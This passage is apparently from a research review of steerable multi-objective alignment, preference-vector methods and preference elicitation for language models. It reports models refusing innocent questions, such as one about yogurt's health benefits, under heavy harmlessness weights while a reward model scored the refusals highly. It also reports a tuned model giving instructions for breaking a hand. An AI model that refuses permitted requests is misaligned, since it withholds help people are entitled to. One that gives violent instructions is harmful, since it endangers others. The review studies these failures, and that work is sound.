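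Hypervolume and spacing don't depend on which setting produced which result, so they would stay the same if the slider worked backwards. Zhong and colleagues therefore also calculated the average weighted score, using the weights the model received at each setting. For the stain responses at weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a correct slider averages 0.75 and a reversed one 0.38. Panacea scored higher than Rewarded Soups on this measure in every test, for example 14.7 to 8.6 with Llama 2.

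The chat tests covered up to ten qualities, including humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, formal and uplifting. To create the training data, Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 3 to answer ordinary instructions in each style. They then measured how well each tuned model predicted held-out answers in each style. They did not score new responses, so a better result for humor, for example, means that the model assigns a higher probability to humorous text. Its own answers may or may not be noticeably funnier.

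The twelvefold advantage with ten objectives also overstates how much better the responses would seem to users. Hypervolume multiplies the gains on all the objectives, so a ten-dimensional box whose sides are 28% longer has about twelve times the volume. With three objectives, the reported advantage corresponds to about 20% per side, so Panacea did keep its lead as the number of objectives rose.

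Panacea even beat 11 models trained separately, one for each setting. Researchers usually treat the performance of such models as an upper bound, but this holds only if training fully optimizes each model. Since Panacea did better, these 11 probably weren't fully optimized. Zhong and colleagues suggest that Panacea gains from what the objectives have in common.

### Training the model to match the vector

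*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Objective Control, which places a label and a weight for each objective before the user's prompt. Training raises the weighted sum of the scores, as in Panacea, but also penalizes the model when its average scores differ from the preference vector by more than a set amount. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), B's scores of (0.6, 0.6) have a mean squared error of 0.01, while A's scores of (0.9, 0.2) have an error of 0.125. The penalty therefore favours balanced results, even where a weighted sum alone would not. However, the even mixture of A and C described earlier would have an error of only 0.0025, although neither response is balanced. Comparing scores with weights also makes sense only if they have similar scales.

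He and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, to check whether the responses followed the slider. They ranked the settings by weight and the results by their balance between the two objectives, then counted how many pairs of settings were in the same order in both rankings. A tau of 1 means that every pair was. Multi-Objective Control scored 1 both for humour against helpfulness and for harmlessness against helpfulness. Rewarded Soups did almost as well, scoring 1 and 0.96. With 11 settings, a score of 0.96 means that one of the 55 pairs was out of order. Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method that writes target scores into the prompt, did worse, at 0.78 and 0.91.

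Most of these methods therefore move the model in the right direction. Kendall's tau doesn't measure how far it moves, so a slider that added only one word to the response at every step could still have a perfect score for length. He and colleagues also measured the average distance between the results at different settings, which was 1.52 for their method and 1.01 for Rewarded Soups. A high average shows that the results aren't all alike, but a slider that jumps between two very different responses can also have one.

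Multi-Objective Control also had the largest hypervolume. It scored 14.2 on humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for the next best method, and 10.2 on harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.3. The model also kept to the order of the weights for most vectors it had not seen in training, so a slider could include positions other than the 11 used in training.

### Choosing which vectors to practise on

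Panacea draws its training vectors from a fixed distribution, and Lee and colleagues found that the choice of distribution strongly affects the results. When they drew mostly balanced vectors, the model learned a good front for harmlessness against helpfulness, but the front for humour against helpfulness collapsed. Drawing mostly extreme vectors restored the humour front.

Averages can hide such failures. Suppose a change in training raises the weighted score by 0.1 for 90% of the vectors and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.08, so a program that maximizes the average will accept the change, even though it lowers the score for users whose vectors are in the 10%.

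Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution of preference vectors during training. In each round, the program draws a few vectors, scores a response for each, and makes vectors with poor scores more likely. It then trains the model on a larger batch drawn from the new distribution. In a test of harmlessness against helpfulness, MAESTRO's weighted score at the worst setting was 0.76. The best competitor, a refinement of Rewarded Soups called Bone Soups, scored 0.41, and Rewarded Soups scored 0.29. The worst setting matters when users try different settings, because a user with unusual preferences may need one that works poorly even when the average score is good.

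The same experiments reversed Panacea's original result. Lee and colleagues' version of Panacea had a smaller hypervolume than Rewarded Soups in all three tests. For harmlessness against helpfulness, the hypervolume was 7.7 for Panacea, 8.8 for Rewarded Soups and 10.6 for MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues had no Panacea code that would run in their setting, so they rebuilt the method and tried several learning rates. The original may work better than their version, or Zhong and colleagues' version of Rewarded Soups may have been weak. Each team reported that its own method won, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than any single comparison suggests.

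Sometimes changing the setting barely changes the response. Lee and colleagues paired a reward model for summary quality with one for faithfulness to the original text, and found that the two models' rankings of responses were almost independent. A response could therefore do well on both, and MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every setting. Even models trained separately for each setting differed only slightly. In such a case the slider is useless, but the user also loses little by leaving it alone. A developer could check for this before offering the slider.

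### Numbers or symbols

In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue against putting numbers in the prompt. They say language models read precise numbers poorly, a claim they take from earlier research on how models handle numbers in general. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they gave numerical weights to a model not trained to follow them, its responses barely changed. A model trained to follow weights for one pair of objectives covered a range four to five times as wide, even when tested on a different pair. An untrained model may therefore do little with numerical weights, but training can fix much of the problem. All of these experiments used small models released by 2024, and newer assistants may follow such instructions better without special training.

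UC-MOA replaces the numbers with symbols. Cheng and colleagues first build a library of functions that each combine the scores differently. The functions can be curved, so one could approximate the judgments of a user who rates a response by its worst score. For each training response, the program finds the function under which that response ranks highest relative to the others, and adds the function's symbol to the prompt. The model learns from these examples what kind of response goes with each symbol.

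A user can choose a symbol by entering a preference vector or by rating a few example responses. If the user rates responses, the program picks the function that best predicts the ratings. The symbols have no natural order, so going from symbol 5 to symbol 6 doesn't mean "slightly more humour", and trying them one by one would be less convenient than moving a slider.

Cheng and colleagues tested control over the trade-off between harmlessness and humour by asking for the ninth function, and the responses scored higher on that function than on any other. This is encouraging, but they tested only one function. They also ran a blind test in which 12 volunteers compared the same five pairs of answers, each with one answer from UC-MOA and one from Rewards-in-Context, and chose the answer that was better for both humour and helpfulness. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes. The reported significance test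 treats the votes as independent, although they concern only five pairs of answers.

### When one slider changes several qualities

Moving a slider labelled "humour" can also change other traits, because the weights must sum to one. If ten personality sliders all stand at 0.1 and a user who only wants a funnier assistant raises humour to 0.55, the other nine, including expertise, formality and helpfulness, must fall to an average of 0.05, half their earlier weight.

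The way a developer measures a quality can cause further side effects. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the humour score came from a classifier that gave higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long explanations, so the humour slider partly controlled brevity. On one set of prompts, the humour and helpfulness scorers ranked two responses in the same order only 36% of the time, compared with about half the time for unrelated scorers. Part of this conflict may come from length rather than humour.

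Something similar could happen in Panacea's chat tests. A model's humorous answers may also be less formal, so training on them could teach it both traits at once. Zhong and colleagues summarize the ten-objective test with the measures described above, which cannot show whether raising one weight disturbs another quality. To find out, researchers would have to change one weight at a time and score the new responses on all ten qualities.

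The harmlessness slider had a more serious side effect. With heavy weights on harmlessness, models trained on one common dataset refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, and the reward model gave these refusals high scores. A user who chose "more harmless" hoping for careful health advice on such a question would get a refusal instead.

### Training, switching and reading

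Three burdens determine whether trying settings is practical, and one is the computing time for training. The developer trains only once, and the newer methods have made training much faster. The table gives the computing time for tests with two objectives, in hours on a single graphics processor.

| Method | Lee and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One model per vector | 101.9 | 726.5 |
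| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 69.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 20.3 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | – |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | – |
| UC-MOA | – | 11.3 |

The figures for the same method differ greatly between columns, which shows how much they depend on the setup. But in both papers, training a separate model for every vector takes several times as much compute as the alternatives.

Switching the setting takes almost no work, as Zhong and colleagues pointed out when they proposed trials. In Panacea the developer overwrites a few numbers, and in Multi-Objective Control or MAESTRO a program edits a line of the prompt. Rewarded Soups requires averaging the stored parameters again, which takes a little longer but involves no further training.

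Generating and reading the new responses takes longer than changing the setting. Panacea's vector affects every layer, and MAESTRO's comes at the start of the prompt, so both models must process the conversation again after each change. UC-MOA puts its symbol after the prompt, so a developer could reuse most of that processing. However quickly the model switches, a user who spends 30 seconds on each response needs five and a half minutes to read one from each of 11 settings. The published comparisons report training time but not the time users would spend.

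### Reward models as judges

Almost all of this evidence depends on reward models, and most tests use the same ones to train the model and to score its responses. A model can therefore appear to follow a setting when it has only learned to produce responses that a particular reward model scores highly. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses with reward models that weren't used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the Pareto front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed. The new harmlessness scorer also penalized the refusal to discuss yogurt that the original had rewarded. Agreement between two scorers is better evidence than a high score from one, but both may give high scores to responses that users don't prefer.

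The tests also covered a narrow range of responses. Lee and colleagues limited theirs to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so their results provide little evidence about long answers, where a user might care most about the balance between detail and brevity. Human evaluation would have been stronger evidence than reward models, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Cheng and colleagues had volunteers judge real responses, but the volunteers compared two systems on a balance that the researchers had chosen. No one in these experiments tried several settings of one model and decided which to keep.

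## Simulated users: how many answers a program needs to find hidden weights

Researchers measure how many comparisons a program needs in practice by testing it on simulated users. They choose each user's hidden preference vector, so they can measure the program's error after every answer, which nobody can do with a real person. Oh and colleagues tested their program AMPLe this way.

### Noisy answers and cautious updates

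A simulated user who always picked the response with the higher weighted score would be unrealistically reliable. AMPLe's simulated users follow a logistic formula, which lets them make mistakes:

P(user picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−reliability × gap))

The gap is the weighted score of x minus that of y. At a reliability of 0, the user answers at random, and as reliability rises towards infinity, the user stops making mistakes. Suppose a user puts a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and has a reliability of 5. They value the wine-stain responses A, B and C at 0.62, 0.60 and 0.48, so they pick A over C 67% of the time but A over B only 52% of the time.

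AMPLe does not take the user's reliability as an input. It starts by giving every preference vector the same probability. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each vector that contradicts the answer by a number γ between 0 and 0.5, multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1 − γ, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A contradicted vector becomes less likely relative to the others, but later answers can raise its probability again if the answer was a mistake.

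For the next question, AMPLe looks for the pair of responses where its current belief puts the odds of the user preferring one over the other closest to even. With this update rule, the best question is the one whose boundary splits that belief in half.

This example covers two rounds with two objectives and a γ of 0.2. The first question is the choice between A and C, which has its boundary at w = 0.5. The user picks A, which favours higher values of w, so the belief that w is above 0.5 rises from 50% to 80%. That 80% is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so the top 50% begins at 1 − 0.5 × 50/80 = 0.6875, which is where the next question should have its boundary. The table shows the belief in each range.

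| Range of w | Start | After the first answer | If the second answer favours higher w | If the second answer favours lower w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 8% | 32% |
| 0.5 to 0.6875 | 18.75% | 30% | 12% | 48% |
| 0.6875 to 1 | 31.25% | 50% | 80% | 20% |

No two of the four stain responses cross at 0.6875, so with only those responses AMPLe would ask about A and B, which cross at 0.57. In the experiments it had 1,000 pairs to choose from and could usually find a closer crossing.

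AMPLe's estimate is the vector with the highest belief, with ties broken at random. Since every contradiction reduces a vector's belief by the same factor, the estimate always comes from the region that contradicts the fewest answers. Suppose the true weight is 0.6 and the user gets the first question wrong. The program then needs five correct answers in a row before the range containing 0.6 alone has the highest belief. For a given set of answers, γ doesn't change the estimate and only affects which question comes next. This may be why Oh and colleagues found that results barely changed when they varied γ from 0.1 to 0.3.

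### What the two theorems prove

The more usual approach is to multiply the belief in each vector by the probability that the logistic formula gives the user's answer. Oh and colleagues prove in their first theorem that this method can settle on the wrong vector. In their counterexample, the user's true weights are (0.1, 0.9), and almost every question compares two responses that differ only on the first objective. Anyone who cares about that objective at all picks the better response, so the answer reveals nothing more about the weights. But the formula makes this answer more probable for users who care more about the first objective, so each repetition pushes the estimate toward a higher weight on it. The program picks its questions at random and rarely asks the one informative question, so its estimate ends up at (1, 0).

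AMPLe avoids this because no vector contradicts the uninformative answers. The informative answer shows that the first weight is below 0.2, and AMPLe picks a value in that range at random. The appendix gives the expected error as zero, but this is true only in that the estimates average 0.1. A single estimate is off by 0.05 on average.

The counterexample also depends on a mismatch between the user, who never makes a mistake, and the program, which assumes a reliability of 1. If the program used the true reliability, the usual update would normally converge, given enough informative questions. Nobody knows a real user's reliability, so the danger is real, but the theorem shows only that the usual update can fail when the program assumes the wrong value.

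The second theorem states that the probability that AMPLe's estimate is off by more than a small distance ε falls as answers accumulate. It requires a pool of questions whose boundaries cut the space of vectors into pieces narrower than ε. The stain responses don't meet this condition. They have no boundary below 3/7, so a user's answers can't distinguish a weight of 0.1 from one of 0.4. The theorem also requires γ to be higher than the user's chance of error on the hardest question in the pool. The user with a weight of 0.6 chooses wrongly between A and B about 47.5% of the time, so γ would have to be above 0.475, and the program would learn very little from each answer. Oh and colleagues note that their experiments don't depend on these assumptions and that the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so only the experiments can show how many answers AMPLe needs.

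### How quickly AMPLe found the weights

The assistant task used harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as objectives, with hidden weights of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The summary task used two measures of summary quality and one of faithfulness to the original, with hidden weights of (0.45, 0.1, 0.45). For each prompt, Oh and colleagues generated 320 responses with a steerable model set to random preference vectors, then drew 1,000 pairs from them as possible questions.

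The simulations compared AMPLe with three alternatives: one asked random questions, one used the usual logistic update, and one did both. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the estimated weights predicted the wrong preference. The noisy users had a reliability of 5, so they answered about 10% of questions wrongly in the assistant task and 23% in the summary task.

| Method | Assistant, perfect answers | Assistant, noisy answers | Summary, perfect answers | Summary, noisy answers |
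|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPLe, 10 answers | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Random questions, AMPLe's update, 10 answers | 4.3 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Chosen questions, usual update, 10 answers | 5.7 | 5.8 | 24.9 | 24.3 |
| Random questions, usual update, 10 answers | 5.8 | 5.5 | 19.4 | 14.1 |
| AMPLe, 20 answers | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 5.8 |

AMPLe was the most accurate in every column, and each of its two parts seems to depend on the other. In the summary task, the usual update was less accurate with chosen questions than with random ones. In both tasks with noisy answers, AMPLe's update was less accurate than the usual one when the questions were random. AMPLe's advantage over the simplest method was small in the noisy assistant task, at 4.0% against 5.5%.

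These figures come from tests in which every question was about the same prompt. When the prompt changed from round to round, AMPLe still beat the alternatives but learned more slowly. A real assistant would more often face changing prompts, since few people want to compare ten pairs of answers to the same prompt.

With four objectives (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), AMPLe converged within 20 rounds when the answers were perfect and within 40 when about 10% were wrong. In steps of 0.1, four weights have 286 possible settings, and singling out one takes at least nine either-or answers, so 20 is reasonable. But a user would have to read two responses per comparison. At 30 seconds each, 20 comparisons would take 20 minutes and 40 would take 40. That might be worthwhile for weights that a user keeps for months, but not for one answer about a stain.

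The choice of hidden weights may have helped, because weights are easier to determine exactly where many question boundaries lie close together. Oh and colleagues chose such weights to show the differences between methods clearly. To test other users, they divided the space of vectors for the assistant task into 12 triangles and averaged the errors in each after 30 noisy answers. AMPLe had the lowest average error in all 12.

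Oh and colleagues also generated responses from each method's estimate after ten answers. AMPLe's response won 75.7% of the time against a method that asked random questions but used AMPLe's update, 83.9% against one that chose its questions but used the usual update, and 82.4% against one that did neither. They present this as a test of whether "users prefer responses yielded by our approach", but the appendix on the win rates mentions no human judges. They probably used the reward models and the hidden weights to pick the winners, so the win rates would be another measure of how accurate the estimates are.

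In one example, the prompt asked for the best way to break someone's hand, and the hidden user put a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness. After five answers, the estimated weights were still far off and the model refused. After 20 answers, they were almost exact and the model gave instructions. With the true weights, it also gave instructions, but it discouraged violence and suggested mediation. Responses can differ in important ways even when the weights are nearly identical, and learning a user's weights accurately can make a model more dangerous.

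### Asking only about open trade-offs

AMPLe looks for questions that reveal the most about the weights, even if neither response is good. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this approach because it may ask a user to compare two responses when a third is better than both. Such a question can still be informative about the weights, as the choice between A and D was. But it is wasteful if the answers are also used to teach the model what a good response looks like, which is the aim of the paper's own method, MPG-DPO.

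MPG-DPO turns each answer into a direction by subtracting the rejected response's scores from the preferred one's. If a user picks B over C, the direction is (0.4, −0.3), so the user gave up 0.3 of brevity for 0.4 of helpfulness. If they also pick B over D, the direction is (0.1, 0.1). Adding positive multiples of these directions produces others, and together they form a *cone*. If the difference between two new responses' scores lies inside the cone, the earlier answers imply which one the user prefers.

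Suppose the model produces responses E, which scores (0.8, 0.3), and F, which scores (0.6, 0.4). The difference is (0.2, −0.1), which equals 3/7 of the first direction plus 2/7 of the second, so the program can discard F without asking. The difference between A and B is (0.3, −0.4), which lies outside the cone, as does its reverse. The user has not yet shown whether they would give up that much brevity for that much helpfulness, so it is worth asking them.

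The program generates eight responses to each prompt. It predicts their scores from those of earlier responses and discards a response only when another is very likely to be better. From the rest, it picks the pair whose comparison varies most across the weights that fit the earlier answers. To guard against mistakes, it ignores a new answer that clearly conflicts with every rule it has learned so far. However, if an early answer was wrong, the program might ignore later answers that were right. AMPLe would gradually correct itself in that situation.

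Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of questions about responses that the cone already rules out falls towards zero. The proof uses the cone the program has learned, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show that this cone matches what the user wants.

After each batch of answers, MPG-DPO also retrains the language model using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Its results therefore measure the quality of the retrained model, not the accuracy of any estimated weights. In tests on three models with about 7 billion parameters, its win rate was 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points above the best competing method's on all three benchmarks scored by win rate. With one of the models, it won 60.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. That fell to 58.9% when Zhang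 and colleagues removed the filter, and to 59.0% when the program picked at random from the responses that passed it. Ordinary DPO with two freshly sampled responses also scored 59.0%, so the gain seems to require both the filter and the non-random choice.

Zhang and colleagues did not test AMPLe itself. Their closest variant chose the questions expected to reveal the most about a single set of weights, and it scored 59.2% on the same benchmark. This suggests that asking about good responses is more useful for training a model than asking about informative ones.

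Language models stood in for users in these experiments. In the main tests, Kimi-K3 supplied all the preferences. To test personalization, Zhang and colleagues used three other models in turn, each supplying the preferences for training and then judging the result. MPG-DPO came first every time, but with one judge its lead was only 0.1 to 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

Even if MPG-DPO's results held for real people, few individuals could answer enough comparisons to train it. One training batch contained 64 comparisons, more than AMPLe's simulated users gave in 40 rounds. The developer would also have to store a separate set of parameters for each user, whereas a preference-conditioned model needs only a new preference vector. MPG-DPO is better suited to tuning a model for an organization or a group with similar preferences.

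### Sparing the user most of the questions

Some methods avoid long series of comparisons by using information already available or easier to give. Liu and colleagues' preference adapter predicts weights from the prompt, so the user doesn't have to answer any questions. They trained one model with the adapter's weights and another with equal weights for every prompt, then had GPT-4o judge the responses. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 50.4% with the adapter's weights and 44.8% with equal weights. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the win rates were 63.5% and 44.2%.

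Part of the second gap comes from a weak baseline. The model with equal weights did worse on Arena-Hard than a model with no preference training, which scored 48.5%. The best method without separate objectives scored 62.0%. Liu and colleagues also present a theorem in favour of prompt-specific weights, but as printed it gives only a lower bound on each approach's loss. It shows that fixed weights must lose something when prompts need different trade-offs, but a low bound for the adapter doesn't prove that its actual loss is small.

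The results suggest that adjusting the trade-off to the prompt can improve the average answer. But the adapter's only input is the prompt, so a user who always wants one-sentence answers would have to say so every time, and the adapter would adjust the trade-off only if its training data contained similar requests.

Users can also describe their priorities in words. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the description and chooses from a long list of options on the user's behalf. Jovine and colleagues tested this on flights, headphones and university exam timetables. In one version, LISTEN-U, the language model turns the description into weights. A program finds the option with the highest weighted sum, and the language model examines that option in full and revises the weights. In the other version, LISTEN-T, the language model picks the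 best option from each of several random batches and then the best of those winners, without using weights.

For each task, an experienced person wrote down their priorities and then ranked the options they considered best, so this test compares the program's choice with a real person's, unlike the tests of AMPLe and MPG-DPO. Both versions generally did better than picking at random, averaging the numerical attributes, or asking the language model to rank the whole list at once.

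LISTEN-U did poorly when people had firm requirements. The headphone buyer had a strict budget and insisted on features such as noise cancellation. A weighted sum cannot express a strict limit, because a high enough score elsewhere can always make up for a breach. When Jovine and colleagues removed these requirements from the description, LISTEN-U improved markedly, while LISTEN-T did about equally well with and without them. They also measured how often randomly chosen weights would select something on the buyer's list of 15 favourites. With the requirements, this happened 5.5% of the time, compared with 19.5% for headphones picked at random from the 77 on offer. The 5.5% figure is low partly because some of the random weights were absurd, such as a preference for high prices. Without the requirements, the figure rose to 24.4%.

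Written descriptions can also be ambiguous. Jovine and colleagues gave the same descriptions to four other people and asked them to choose. Some chose very well, but many of their top choices were not among the writer's favourites. Four people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that a description can leave out much of what its writer wants, whoever reads it.

An interview followed by comparisons could fill in some of what a description omits. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, designed such a system for home seekers. A language model interviews the user about limits, such as the highest acceptable rent, and about which features matter most. The program uses the interview to form a starting estimate of the user's preferences, then refines it with 25 comparisons.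 They tested the system on property listings from Madrid, with language models playing four kinds of home seeker, such as a student on a tight budget.

The results depended heavily on how the program used the interview. When the language model stated the weights as numbers, the final estimate ordered only 48.8% of pairs of homes correctly, which is no better than guessing. When the model only ranked the features by importance and the program drew random weights based on that ranking, the final estimate ordered 61.3% correctly. Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute the poor result to overconfidence in wrong weights, from which the program never recovered. This indirectly supports the view that precise weights are hard to state, although here one language model was stating them on behalf of another.

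But the interview itself added little. A fixed starting belief that the researchers wrote by hand and used for everyone reached 60.5%, and the difference from 61.3% is well within the margin of error. Eichelbeck and colleagues suspect that the fixed belief happened to suit all four home seekers because they would all prefer a lower price, and that it would work less well for a more varied population.

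Even the best of these figures is far below AMPLe's accuracy after 20 answers. The tasks differ in many ways, including the number of features and the type of user. AMPLe also starts with the correct assumption that its users judge by a weighted sum of scores it has access to, whereas the housing program has to learn the shape of the user's preferences from the answers. This advantage probably explains some of AMPLe's speed, but it would not exist with a real person.

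### From simulated users to people

AMPLe's simulated users follow the weighted sum that the program assumes, so the experiments show how efficiently it finds the weights of someone who fits its assumptions, but not how often real people fit them. If a user cares about a quality that no reward model measures, such as whether the response sounds condescending, AMPLe will still return a preference vector, and its output won't show that the vector describes the user poorly.

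The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, so they tend to cancel out over many questions, but people can make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a user with a true weight of 0.5 picks the first response they see unless the second is better by at least 0.1, and the program always shows the more helpful response first. If the two responses' differences on helpfulness and brevity add up to 1, the user's answers will be consistent with a weight of 0.6. More questions will only narrow the program's estimate around the wrong weight. A developer can fix this bias by randomizing the order, as Zhang and colleagues did for their language-model judge. A preference for confident-sounding answers would be harder to remove, because changing the order doesn't affect it.

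Language models that play users seem more realistic because they don't have to follow a formula. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, used them to build a tutoring benchmark in which simulated students with hidden preference profiles choose between answers in six teaching styles. Their measure counts how far both displayed answers fall short of the student's best available one, so it penalizes a program for showing a poor answer just to learn from it. AMPLe's tests have no such penalty. But researchers still decide what the hidden profiles contain, and a language model may portray a student as a stereotype. Eichelbeck and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that their simulated home seekers' answers were not fully consistent.

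Experiments with human participants don't always test the participants' own preferences. Chen and colleagues recruited 21 people to test their interactive short-list method on AI-generated magazine covers, which varied in realism and in how vivid the colours were. The researchers told each participant which balance to aim for, much as they would set a simulated user's hidden vector. The experiment therefore shows whether people can convey an assigned goal by answering the program's questions.

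A stronger test is to infer weights from some of a person's choices and check whether they predict the rest. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports two such experiments, in which 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. The method describes the inferred preferences in ordinary language so that users can see and correct them. Using the participants' corrections made predictions more accurate for choices not used to infer the weights, so people could supply information that their choices alone had not revealed. A program like AMPLe cannot take such corrections as input.

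AMPLe is also limited by its assumption of one fixed preference vector for all tasks and contexts, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. Their test with changing prompts kept the hidden weights fixed, so it did not relax this assumption. A real user might want a full page about a stain and a single sentence about the weather. AMPLe would treat the conflict as noise and look for the one vector that contradicts the fewest answers. Only records of what people actually choose can show how often that vector would be wrong.

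## Records of human judgement: whether people have stable weights

A program can find a user's weights only if the user has some. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) fitted weights to people's early choices in the MultiPref dataset and tested them on later ones. Each evaluator in MultiPref compared pairs of language model responses, marking which was better on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and by how much, then gave an overall preference. The test needs no reward model, because it compares each person's choices with that person's own judgements of the responses on these qualities.

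### Fitting weights to early choices

For each of 80 evaluators, Pan and colleagues took up to the first 1, 2, 4 or 8 comparisons in which the qualities conflicted, such as a pair with one more helpful and one more truthful response. They ruled out any weights that contradicted the evaluator's overall preferences in these comparisons, and required every quality to have a weight of at least 0.01. They then tested 4,847 later records, predicting a choice only if every remaining set of weights favoured the same response. If no weights fitted an evaluator's answers, they predicted only the cases where one response dominated the other.

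The table leaves out predictions that dominance alone would have made, and cases where the evaluator had no overall preference.

| Limit on conflicts per evaluator | Conflicts used in total | Evaluators whom no weights fitted | Extra predictions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 0 | 61 | 5 (8%) |
| 2 | 117 | 1 | 89 | 12 (13%) |
| 4 | 180 | 2 | 106 | 16 (15%) |
| 8 | 225 | 4 | 95 | 16 (17%) |

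At most 5% of evaluators gave answers that no weights could explain. This is weak evidence that people have weights, because most evaluators supplied very few conflicts. Even with a limit of eight, the average was under three. With three qualities, three conflicts divide the triangle of possible weights into at most seven regions, each matching one pattern of answers. Three either-or answers have eight possible patterns, so random answers would fit some set of weights up to seven times in eight. With eight conflicts, random answers would fit at most about 14% of the time, but the totals imply that no more than 11 evaluators had that many.

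The later choices are more informative. With a limit of four conflicts, the fitted weights predicted about 85% of the extra cases correctly, so early choices help predict later ones. But if people had fixed weights and never made mistakes, there would be no errors, because the program predicted only when all the remaining weights agreed. The error rate also didn't fall when the program used more answers, although the numbers are too small to show that it really rose.

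The 85% also doesn't prove that the weights are personal, because one set of weights for everybody might predict just as well. In HUMAINE, a larger dataset with four qualities, Pan and colleagues used no personal information and assumed only that each weight lay between 0.2 and 0.4. When three qualities favoured one response and the fourth favoured the other, this assumption was enough to predict the winner, and only 28 of 723 predictions were wrong.

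Trade-offs also mattered less often than preference-vector theory might suggest. Evaluators had a clear overall preference in 3,515 of the later MultiPref records. In 93% of these, one response dominated the other on the evaluator's own marks, so weights could have decided the preference in at most 7%. Some of this dominance may be a halo effect, in which a person who likes a response overall marks it as better on everything.

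### Disagreement about the qualities themselves

Using a preference vector means assuming that users agree on the scores and differ only in how much each score counts. Pan and colleagues tested this by replacing each evaluator's marks with the average marks of three other people who had judged the same pair. Among the 2,707 clear preferences for which dominance gave a prediction both before and after the replacement, wrong predictions rose from 16 (0.6%) to 780 (28.8%). The increase was about as large when they used one other person's marks instead of an average.

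People therefore often disagree about which response is more helpful or truthful. A reward model applies one view of helpfulness to everyone, and changing the weights cannot correct it for a user with a different view. If that user compares responses so that a program can estimate their weights, the program will treat the disagreement as a difference in weights or as noise.

Some disagreements do look like differences in weights. In 23 pairs, the qualities conflicted and all four evaluators agreed which response was better on each quality. Evaluators still chose opposite overall winners in seven of these pairs, and in four of the seven, the people who disagreed had given identical marks. This never happened in the 50 pairs where all four agreed on the qualities and the qualities didn't conflict.

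### What people say matters and what they reward

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) can be used to compare stated priorities with behaviour. In late 2023, 1,500 people rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities of AI responses were to them. They then held several conversations, rating the answers that up to four models gave to each opening prompt. Afterwards they rated how well their preferred answer had done on each quality and how much that quality had influenced their choice. In the original analysis, stated importance was not highly correlated with either later rating.

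Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of the rated responses, from 1,396 participants, to find out what people rewarded when they judged several answers to the same prompt. They first measured seven qualities by simple features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. If stated priorities guided the ratings, people who cared more about safety should have rewarded caution more. On average, participants whose relative priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher rewarded a one-standard-deviation increase in the matching feature by only 0.09 points more on a 100-point scale, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

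However, this could mean that counting cautionary phrases is a poor way to measure safety. The researchers therefore also measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. On this measure, people tended to favour models that others considered strong on the qualities they had called important. The effect rose to 0.93 points, and it disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

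The survey didn't cover length, which had a much larger effect on ratings. Each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Participants' priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length. But people who asked for shorter answers more often than longer ones gave length less weight in their other conversations, and this held even when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations. A developer may therefore learn more by asking "Would you like shorter answers?" than by asking how much conciseness matters on a scale from 0 to 100.

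### Personal weights are hard to measure

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also estimated how much the weights varied between people and between one person's conversations. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. The researchers found stable differences between people for five of the twelve text features they measured, but for most features the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

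Estimates for individuals were very unreliable. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each, the average correlation between the halves was 0.02. This result is compatible with people having stable weights, because the median participant had only six conversations. Even in simulated data with stable differences of the estimated size, the highest correlation was 0.044, for the weight on length. A standard formula relating reliability to test length suggests that a correlation of 0.7 would require very roughly 150 conversations per half.

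Participants were much more consistent in the reasons they gave for their choices, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76 across the same random halves. A user can therefore give consistent explanations even when the weights behind their ratings are almost impossible to measure.

For the same reason, personal information barely improved predictions. A model with one set of weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The table shows how much that accuracy changed with other information or a better general model.

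| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Add weights estimated from the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
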